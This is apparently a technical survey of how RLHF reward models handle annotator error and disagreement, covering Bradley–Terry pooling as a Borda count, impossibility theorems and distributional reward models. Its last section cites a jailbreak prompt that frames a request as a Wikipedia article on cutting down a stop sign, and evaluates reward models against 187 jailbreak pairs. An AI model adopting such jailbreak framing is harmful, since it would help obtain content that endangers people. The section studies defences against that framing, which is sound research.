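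No one has published a measurement of how much the 10% term helped. Christiano and colleagues tested several parts of their method by removing them one at a time, but they did not remove this term.

### From video clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators picked the best of four texts, and the researchers minimized

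−log [exp(r(chosen)) / (sum of exp(r) over the four texts)],

which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options. (The printed version lacks the minus sign.) The 10% term is gone, without comment. Christiano was an author of this paper and of the two OpenAI papers described next, neither of which has the term in its loss, so the team can hardly have been unaware of it. It may simply have made little difference, since one model often wrote all the options and they tended to be similar. At a gap of 1, the plain formula gives the better of two options a 73% chance and the version with random answers gives it 71%.

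In this project, the labelling company Scale AI modelled each freelancer's reliability separately from the reward model. It had trusted annotators answer a set of benchmark questions, mixed these questions into the freelancers' work, and tracked its confidence in each freelancer. It removed those who did badly, and the reward model's loss then gave equal weight to every remaining label.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more work into managing their annotators. They paid new recruits to label a shared set of summaries, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Annotators gave their preferences on a nine-point confidence scale, but the reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred. The researchers also worked out how confident each annotator had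 to be for 80% of their answers to match the researchers' own. They used these thresholds to choose validation data for the reward model, but not in its loss.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 annotators after testing candidates on flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. They also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked them which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Each annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs of responses.

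| | Annotators | Agreement between annotators | Labels per item | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | not reported | not reported | not reported | 10% random answers |
| Ziegler and colleagues | not reported | 38% (cheerful stories), 46% (Reddit summaries) | five for 5% of items, otherwise one | none |
| Stiennon and colleagues | at least 36, thanked by name | 72% | usually one | none |
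| Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | 72.6% | usually one | none |

Random choice would give 25% agreement in Ziegler and colleagues' task, with its four options, and 50% in the later two.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a general assistant and updated its reward model about once a week with fresh comparisons. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes each of these comparisons as a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice of the more helpful or more harmless response, depending on the task. The researchers collected the two kinds of comparison separately, which divided the data by the question asked but not by annotator.

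### What the pooled loss leaves out

For two options, the loss in the OpenAI language-model papers is the standard Bradley–Terry one, averaged over all comparisons:

L(r) = −(1/N) × sum over i of log σ(r(x_i, chosen_i) − r(x_i, rejected_i)),

where x_i is the prompt in comparison i and N is the number of comparisons. (Ouyang and colleagues average within each prompt first, so that a long ranking doesn't count for more than a short one.) The result is a pooled reward model, a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons without their identities. An annotator who answers ten times as many questions as another has ten times the influence.

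A fuller model shows what is missing:

P(k prefers a to b) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) σ(β_k(x) × (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) + d_k(a, b)).

Here ε is the rate of random answers, β_k(x) is how closely annotator k's choices follow the reward on prompt x, and d_k(a, b) is any consistent bias the annotator has towards a over b, such as a preference for confident prose or a false belief about who is president of South Africa. The pooled loss sets ε to 0, every β_k(x) to 1 and every d_k to 0. Christiano and colleagues used the same values, except that they set ε to 0.1.

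Fixing β_k(x) removes from the model any error particular to a person or varying with the question, except the extra noise on close calls. Setting d_k to 0 removes systematic error and error caused by false belief. Of the five features of an explicit rationality model, only the separation of reward from error remains, as logistic noise that is the same for everyone. Under the model, every annotator has the same chance of picking the worse response to any prompt at a given reward gap. But annotators still have habits and false beliefs. If many of them share one, fitting can account for their votes only by changing r, so the shared error becomes part of the reward.

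### Reasons for pooling

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to get as many comparisons as possible, and Ouyang and colleagues did so because of cost. These reasons explain why they did not repeat labels, but neither group, in setting out its loss, explains why it leaves the annotators out. For simulated control tasks, *B-Pref* (2021) comes closer to an explanation. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula without assuming that the developer knows how, or how badly, a person errs, and it concedes that this could lead to poor inferences. It suggests estimating people's irrationality as future work, and control-task researchers later modeled annotators separately.

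Each annotator's reliability can be estimated even when every comparison has only one label. Crowd-BT, the flip model from 2013, checks an annotator's answers against scores fitted to everyone's answers, so two people needn't judge the same pair. Its designers used it with at most 40 comparisons per person. If InstructGPT's 40 annotators had shared its 33,000 training prompts evenly, each would have ranked the responses to about 830 of them, which is plenty to estimate one reliability score per person.

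Single labels hide where people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues show two summaries of a Reddit post about wedding planning. One misstates the poster's doubts, and the other is accurate but misses the gist. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second. With the usual single label, the training data would have contained only one of those seven votes.

This also makes it hard to know how good a reward model is. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That could happen if about 84% of annotators favoured the same response on every pair, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match 84% of individual answers. It could also happen if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no model could match more than 72.6%. The reward models matched 72.4% of answers from the annotators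 who had supplied their training data, which is about 11 points below the best possible result in the first case and almost equal to it in the second.

Repeated labels can help to separate these cases. On the pairs where Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels, taking the most common of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, researchers included, independently sided with the majority view 83% of the time on every pair, agreement would rise to 78%. If the disagreement came entirely from evenly split pairs, agreement wouldn't rise at all. The extra labels therefore seem to have carried useful information, but the calculation can't establish whether the other 17% of answers were mistakes or reflected different preferences.

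#### Screening

Estimating each annotator's reliability separately adds little when all annotators are about equally good, and careful hiring might make them so. Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out annotators who agreed less with others didn't improve the reward model, which seems to support this. But that result only compares giving those annotators full weight with giving them none. Crowdsourcing methods would have kept their answers at a reduced weight, because even a mediocre annotator's answers contain some information.

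Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators who had passed their screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group hired from the same companies without the test. The test was meant mainly to find people who would notice sensitive content, rather than to improve consistency, but there is no sign that it produced a group too uniform to need modelling. A test of agreement with researchers also can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one who prefers shorter answers than the researchers do.

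Whether that second candidate is wrong depends on whose judgment the annotators are supposed to represent. Stiennon and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment. They hired annotators because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. By that standard, departing from the researchers' view is an error, and it makes sense to fit a single reward. Even so, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of pairs. They agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, so discussion could remove much of their disagreement, though people also give way to each other when they talk.

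Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a summarization model on human feedback in 2020, warned that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard for tasks on which people disagree about what a model should do. InstructGPT had to answer requests of every kind, including some on controversial subjects, but Ouyang and colleagues trained its reward model with essentially the same loss as the summarization reward model.

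#### Generalization by a large network

A reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so it can learn about as much from one noisy label on each of three similar prompts as from three labels on one prompt. This is a good reason to spend a fixed budget on new comparisons rather than on repeat labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

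Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the learned reward worked for annotators it hadn't been trained on. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. This is decent evidence that the reward models hadn't just learned the quirks of particular annotators, but much weaker evidence that the annotators wanted the same thing. If five of the eight people in every group always preferred the longer response and the other three always preferred the shorter one, a model that always predicted the longer response would be right 62.5% of the time on every group, and the test would show no drop.

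### When averaging works

The pooled loss also relies on errors cancelling out over many comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that averaging more labels would not resolve all the difficulties of an ambiguous task, and proposed asking clearer questions instead, such as what is wrong with a summary. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

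Suppose that there is a right answer, and that the shorter of two responses is better by a reward gap of 0.4. If annotators have only independent logistic noise, each picks the shorter one with probability σ(0.4), or 0.60. Now suppose instead that they all feel a pull of 1 towards the longer response. Each then picks the shorter one with probability σ(0.4 − 1), or 0.35. The chance that a majority picks the better response is:

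| Annotators | Independent error only | Shared pull towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

With independent error, more annotators make the right answer nearly certain, and the gap that best fits the pooled votes approaches 0.4. Carelessness doesn't change this much. If half of all answers were random, the fitted gap would shrink to about 0.2, but the shorter response would still come out ahead. With the shared pull, the fitted gap approaches −0.6, and further votes only make that wrong figure more precise. (When annotators want different things there may be no right answer to recover, and pooling then amounts to a kind of vote count, the Borda count, as researchers showed in 2023.)

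Annotators in these projects shared some biases. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copying because it was quick. If those annotators also answered more questions, the pooled loss gave their shortcut extra weight.

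The agreement rates fit this account, though with a complication. On Reddit summaries, two annotators agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%. If everyone had erred independently around the same right answers, with errors spread evenly over the other options, a researcher and an annotator should have agreed about 53% of the time. The paper's table gives 38%, plus or minus 5. On the cheerful stories, the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the table's 44%. But the main text gives different figures for agreement between researchers and annotators: 38% on stories and 46% on summaries, which the table lists as the rates for pairs of annotators. If the text is right, the shortfall is in the stories instead.

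Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people and the larger reward model to choose between the original and edited versions. People preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time and the reward model 82.8%. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 76.4% and 62.6%. The reward model therefore favoured longer summaries considerably more than these people did, so shared human error can't fully explain its bias. Longer summaries often cover more of a post, and the reward model may have learned to use length as a stand-in for coverage.

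Errors from a single ranking are not independent either. If an InstructGPT annotator ranked nine responses and mistakenly put the best one last, eight of the 36 resulting comparisons would be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that comparisons from one ranking were strongly correlated. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, so they processed each ranking as a unit. This solved the overfitting, but the eight wrong comparisons would still all train the model to score the best response too low.

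The developers' instructions can also influence annotators' judgments in the same direction, since every annotator reads them. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility about what can be known. They suspect that annotators therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. For example, when a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

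## Disagreement as hidden context: the Borda count result of 2023

A pooled reward model treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer, an idea that researchers in language annotation had challenged years earlier. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that people interpret sentences subjectively, so a crowd's labels for a sentence show the range of its reasonable readings. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) identifies two practices that hide this range: asking too few people about each item and taking a majority vote. Disagreement can come from an ambiguous item rather than a bad annotator even if Aroyo and Welty's broader claim, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, is false. That claim is hard to accept for a question such as who is president of South Africa.

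Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such disagreement does to a reward model. They write u(a, z) for the utility of response a, where z is the hidden context: anything that affects the annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. Given z, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. The rest of the randomness comes from z, which varies between comparisons, so

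P(a beats b) = the probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting as half.

Different causes of disagreement fit this formula. If the five annotators who compared the necklace responses have different tastes, z is the annotator's identity, which a pooled dataset leaves out. If they pictured different shoppers, z is the imagined shopper. z can also be the instructions. When a reward model is trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness and its harmlessness comparisons, its input doesn't include which of the two each comparison judged, though this can often be inferred from the prompt. z can also be error, such as the random noise in perception from which the Bradley–Terry model can be derived.

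This generality has a drawback, because z now covers both error and taste. One annotator's false belief that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa is part of z, and so is another annotator's taste for short answers. Developers would want to correct the first and perhaps respect the second, but the formula doesn't distinguish them. Averaging u over z doesn't help either, because a bias that most annotators share remains in the average.

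### How pooling adds up the votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a single reward to such data with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the options by the Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other options, with a comparison against itself counting as half. The theorem assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, sample every pair equally often and let each option have its own score.

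The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering any one score must make no difference to first order, which means that for every option a,

sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of P(a beats c).

The left side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict for a if it meets each option once, and the right side is the average number that annotators give it. Let f(t) be the number of wins that a score of t would predict. This function is the same for every option and increases with t, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher score. Dividing the wins by the number of options gives the Borda count. The argument also works if the developers add the usual penalty on large scores, and it doesn't require annotators to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

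In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. They trace the ranking result, in nearly its present form, to 2009. The 2023 paper contributed the application of the ranking result to hidden context in RLHF.

Borda count can disagree with both average utility and the majority, as in an example from the paper's proofs where the 10% of annotators who value b at 1 are among the 40% who value a at 0.

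| Option | Utility | Average utility | Wins against the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of annotators, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% against b, 60% against c | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against a, 90% against c | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against a, 10% against b | 0.33 |

Option a has the highest average utility and wins both of its head-to-head votes, but b gets the highest score because it beats c so often. The fitted score for b is about 0.15 higher than the score for a, which predicts that 54% of annotators prefer b to a, but only 40% do.

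If developers took a majority vote on each pair before fitting, option a would come first instead. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this, which replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, where options are ranked by how many majority votes they win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of options it beats for each value of the hidden context z, averaged over z. The count therefore depends only on how each annotator ranks the options. An annotator who strongly prefers one response has no more influence on its score than one who barely prefers it to the rest.

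Borda count favours compromises. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. On average, the long and short summaries score 1.33 and the medium one scores 1. But if everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it ranks first by Borda count. Whether that is a fault depends on what developers want, since a response that nobody strongly dislikes may be a sensible choice for a shared assistant.

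#### Dependence on the comparison set

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with, and how often. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses. The first type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second type values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the second response also has the highest Borda count. When the third response makes up 4%, the first response has the highest Borda count, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

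The researchers used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often this could happen. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated each political group's rewards from its answers. Changing how often each option appeared, without removing any, altered the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. The 20% is only a rough guide to language-model data, because survey options aren't chatbot responses and the reward estimates depend on a further assumption about how people choose.

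This sensitivity matters more with language models because they often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of unrelated responses, so the reward partly depends on how many near-copies the model happened to produce. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones, but developers must then decide when two responses count as similar.

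#### Shared parameters and cycles

The theorem lets each response have its own score, which a real reward model with shared parameters doesn't do. Many prompts also have only two responses, and for those the Borda count is just the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. Even when every annotator prefers one response to another, the fitted reward can rank the pair the wrong way round, which Borda count never does. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the target of the loss, which an actual network may miss.

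Pooled preferences may also form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of three responses in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. All three have the same Borda count, so the pooled fit gives them equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. A larger network can't fix this, because no set of three scores can reproduce the cycle. The paper also shows that a richer internal representation of the responses loses less information but can expose more such cycles. In its experiments, a representation of intermediate size often gave the lowest loss.

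### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain from lying under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore can too. Suppose the necklace prompt has a third response, a history of gold mining. Three of the five annotators rank the responses long, short, history, and two rank them short, long, history. If everyone compares every pair honestly, the long response gets eight votes (three against the short one and five against the history), and the short response gets seven. If the two who prefer the short response instead claim to prefer the history to the long response, the long response drops to six votes, and the short one wins with seven.

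To vote strategically, the two annotators need to know roughly how the others will vote and to care what the model ends up writing. Paid annotators may not know or care. Users who rate a product's answers are more likely to care, and an organised group of them could find out what others prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive from theory and don't report any cases. A strategic vote would be hard to spot in pooled data, where it is one more effect of the hidden context z.

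### Why comparisons can't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling users' preferences with the example of a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

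The paper suggests that 80% of users might be high-income. Suppose that seeing the information lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 10. The average change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so showing the information does more good than harm. But the alternative wins 80% of comparisons, and the pooled reward model scores showing the information 1.39 lower.

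Now suppose that each low-income user gains only 2. The average becomes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so the chatbot should leave the information out. The comparisons are the same as before, with 80% against including it. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of cases like this to prove their impossibility theorem, which states that every method that learns a reward from anonymous comparisons gets the order of average utilities wrong for some preferences, even with unlimited data.

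The college-aid example goes wrong because opinions vary far more about one option than about the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling recovers the order of average utilities if the deviations from the average, u(a, z) minus its mean over z, are independent between options and have the same distribution for each. They also need a technical condition, that small differences between the deviations are possible. Under these conditions, if a has a higher average than b, it beats b more than half the time. It also does at least as well as b against any third option, because its deviations have the same distribution and its average is higher, so its Borda count is higher than b's.

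Independent errors of similar size on every response would meet this condition, but differences in taste usually won't. An annotator who likes long answers values all of them more than average, so the deviations for two long responses are correlated.

#### Annotators who answer at random on close calls

One objection is that real annotators are less decisive than those in the theorem. If they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who stands to gain 10 will almost never choose against the grant information, while someone who stands to gain 2 will do so 12% of the time. The share of comparisons that favour the information then depends on the strength of the preference. It is 41.5% with a gain of 10 and 39.1% with a gain of 2.

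Other combinations of gains and losses can produce the same share in favour. If low-income users gain 2 and high-income users lose 0.853 instead of 1, the share is again 41.5%, but the average is now −0.28 instead of 1.2. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of annotator, anonymous comparisons can't determine the order of average rewards under any continuous model of how people choose. They also show that the problem extends to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Like the pooled reward model, DPO follows the Borda count.

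A method can still get fairly close to the best average reward. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for annotators whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and who share a rationality coefficient β. With one comparison per annotator and a large β, the best possible method's average reward is, in the worst case, lower than the optimum by a factor of about β/2, and Borda count's is lower by a factor of at least about β. The guarantees get worse as β grows because decisive annotators reveal less about how much they care.

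#### Whether the average is the right target

These results count as failures only if developers should want the average. Shirali and colleagues defend the average by noting that comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each type's rewards. A rule such as "help the worst-off type" would give different answers depending on those constants, so only weighted sums of the types' rewards are well defined, and equal weight per person is the natural choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that an average can give too much power to a small group with extreme preferences and that Borda count limits that power.

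The average also assumes a common scale. A Bradley–Terry model with β fixed at 1 scales each annotator's rewards by how consistently that annotator chooses. If low-income students answered more carelessly, with a β of 0.5, their apparent gain would be 5 instead of 10, and they would have less weight in the average even though they need the money just as much.

### Linking answers from the same person

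Developers can partly avoid the impossibility by recording which answers came from the same person, even if they know nothing else about that person. Suppose 50% of annotators choose the long necklace response. They may all be indifferent and choose at random, or half may always choose it and half never. If developers ask each annotator twice, the chance that an annotator chooses the long response both times is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second.

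Shirali and colleagues build a correction to DPO on this idea. They train a model to predict how often one person would make two given choices, which shows how much choice probabilities vary between people. From that they estimate V, the variance of the reward gap across people, and replace the usual probability σ(m), where m is the average gap, with

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In a simulation with three types of annotator, ordinary DPO preferred compromise responses while the corrected version moved towards those with the highest average reward. But the formula is an approximation for modest differences between people. In the college-aid example with a gain of 10, it would give the grant information a probability of −0.16 of winning, when the true figure is 0.415.

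Asking the same person again separates lasting differences from momentary ones, but it does not always separate taste from error. The annotator who thinks Zuma is president will choose the same wrong answer both times, and this method would count her belief as a preference.

#### Answers from every type

With a label from every type on every pair, Shirali and colleagues can recover the average exactly. Their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that a unanimous panel favours b over a are

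exp(sum over the panel of each member's reward gap between b and a).

In a panel of four high-income students and one low-income student who gains 10, the gaps add up to 10 − 4 = 6, so unanimous panels favour showing the grant information by about 403 to 1. If the low-income student gains only 2, the sum is −2 and unanimous panels oppose it by about 7 to 1. The method gives the right answer in both versions, but only about 0.5% of panels would be unanimous in the first and 4% in the second.

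Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods such as DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss that recovers the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards, but they then have to train and store several models.

The researchers tested the unanimous-panel method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. The figures for DPO were 71.7% and 67.4%. But to make the training data, they redrew the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed, which is easy in a simulation but would be very expensive with people.

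#### Rankings of three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) draws on econometrics to show that binary comparisons don't identify annotators' hidden preferences when each annotator supplies limited data, even if the number of annotators is unlimited. Rankings of three or more responses do identify them, even when the rankings are incomplete.

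One ranking per person can distinguish a divided population from one that ranks at random, even when one pairwise comparison per person can't. Suppose half of the annotators rank three summaries in the order long, medium, short and the other half in the reverse order. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone ranked the summaries at random. But with random rankings the medium summary would come first a third of the time, and here it never does.

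Chidambaram and colleagues use the result to motivate a version of DPO that uses EM to discover types of annotator and trains a language model for each. It then combines the models to minimize the largest loss that any type suffers from the compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe a less demanding requirement. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types. They add that an annotator's response time can also indicate how strong a preference is.

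*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) describes a further ambiguity. When annotators must choose one of two responses, a split vote may reflect lasting differences between annotators, answers such as "no preference" that the forced choice hides, or both. The early video-clip experiments let annotators declare a tie, which keeps some of that information with little extra effort.

### Writing the context into the prompt

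If missing context caused the disagreement, developers could supply that context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose first choosing a context, then judging the responses given that context. If annotators split between two answers to "Why is the sky blue?", specifying the context makes the choice easy. A request to be scientific favours an explanation about light, and a request to explain it to a five-year-old favours one about a flashlight.

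They justify the approach with a bound on the error. If c is the true context and ĉ is the model's guess, the error in the predicted reward gap is at most

|true gap given c − predicted gap given c| + |predicted gap given c − predicted gap given ĉ|.

If the model judges well once it has the context, the first term is small and the remaining problem is guessing the context. Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators' time might be better spent describing contexts than comparing responses to ambiguous prompts.

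To test the first term, GPT-4 Turbo was used to write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. One example is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, where the better response depends on whether the essay should cover nutrition and history, or economics. Because each preference reverses with the context, every model was right about half the time without it. Given a one-sentence criterion, a seven-billion-parameter reward model reached 86.7% accuracy, and 98.5% after training on such examples. When the context was instead a story about the person asking, the model reached 74.9% before training and 96.2% after. The examples were deliberately easy, and people agreed with the intended answers on at least 95% of a small sample.

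Models of the time didn't always use the context. The researchers added an instruction to prefer bad responses, which should have made models disagree with most of the original choices. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with 70% of users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39%.

The gains on ordinary human preferences were much smaller than on the synthetic examples. On Chatbot Arena, using contexts that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and the two responses raised the trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the answer. The small first gain may mean that the inferred contexts were inaccurate, or that context explains less of the disagreement than the proposal assumes, and the experiment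 can't distinguish between these explanations.

A context can also describe a person and apply to many prompts. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. Their trained model matched 53% of these choices with no profile, 80% with the true profile, and 76% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices. Because a language model made the choices from a written description, they contain few of the slips and false beliefs of real annotators. A profile inferred from real annotators' past choices would reflect their habitual mistakes as well as their tastes.

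## Reward models that output a distribution, 2023–2026

Developers often have no record of the context that made annotators disagree, but a reward model can still learn from the comparisons which responses people tend to disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooling amounts to a Borda count, proposed distributional preference learning for this purpose. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to cover the response's utilities under different values of the hidden context, such as different annotators.

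In the mean-and-variance version, the network has two outputs for each response, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which define a normal distribution. The method assumes that each response draws a score from its own distribution, independently of the other response, and that the higher score wins. This gives

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Training lowers −log P(chosen beats rejected), as with an ordinary reward model. Suppose the long necklace response has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the short one has 0.8 and 0.5. The formula then gives the long response a 60% chance of winning, which matches the 3–2 vote.

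The categorical version uses ten fixed scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the network assigns a probability to each. If p_i(a) is the probability that a has the i-th score, then

P(a beats b) = sum over i and j of p_i(a) × p_j(b) × w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if the i-th score is higher than the j-th, ½ if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The loss is again the negative logarithm. This version can represent a response that half of annotators love and half hate, whereas a normal distribution would put most of its probability in between, where nobody's score is.

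Distributional preference learning aims to use the spread of these distributions to measure disagreement among people, which is different from uncertainty due to limited data. Five votes on the necklace responses are too few to show whether 60% of people prefer the long one. Five million votes would make that share almost certain, but the other 40% would still disagree. Researchers usually measure uncertainty due to limited data by training several reward models on the same data and checking where their scores differ.

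### How much the visible text explains

To summarize the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow a measure from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

The variance of the means is taken over all responses. An r² of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in utility, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden context.

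They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. At first, the reward models could infer this from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to get a harmful response. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. When it relabeled comparisons by the original standard, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

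For mean-and-variance models, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For categorical models, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values on the combined data show that both types of model detected the added conflict without being given any information about it, although the researchers had made the conflict stronger than in the original data.

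The values themselves are harder to interpret. On the same helpfulness data, the hidden share of the variation is 11% in one version and 37% in the other. This may be partly because the categorical loss includes a small bonus for spreading the probability out, which the researchers added to stabilize training. A more basic problem is that, as with an ordinary reward model, adding a different constant to the means for each prompt leaves the mean-and-variance loss unchanged, but it changes the variance of the means across prompts and therefore r². The measure is therefore most useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of model and similar prompts.

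### Optimizing a low quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the distributions to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful response from a chatbot. Some jailbreaks make helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. For example, one asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A compliant response is both helpful and harmful, so its distribution should be wide.

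To correct this, they score each response by its 0.01 quantile, the value its score falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. The long necklace response would get −2.3 and the short one −0.4, so the short one would now rank higher despite its lower mean.

The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful one, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful response. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

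| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the low quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
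| Categorical, using the low quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the risk-averse rule of scoring by the low quantile, since learning a distribution and using its mean made the results slightly worse. The standard combined model preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs. The categorical model did so in 60 pairs when scored by the mean and in 25 when scored by the low quantile. The categorical model was about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model under either rule.

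The test covers only the reward models' choices between existing responses from ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers didn't train a language model on the low quantile, so they couldn't see whether it would produce new harmful responses that score well.

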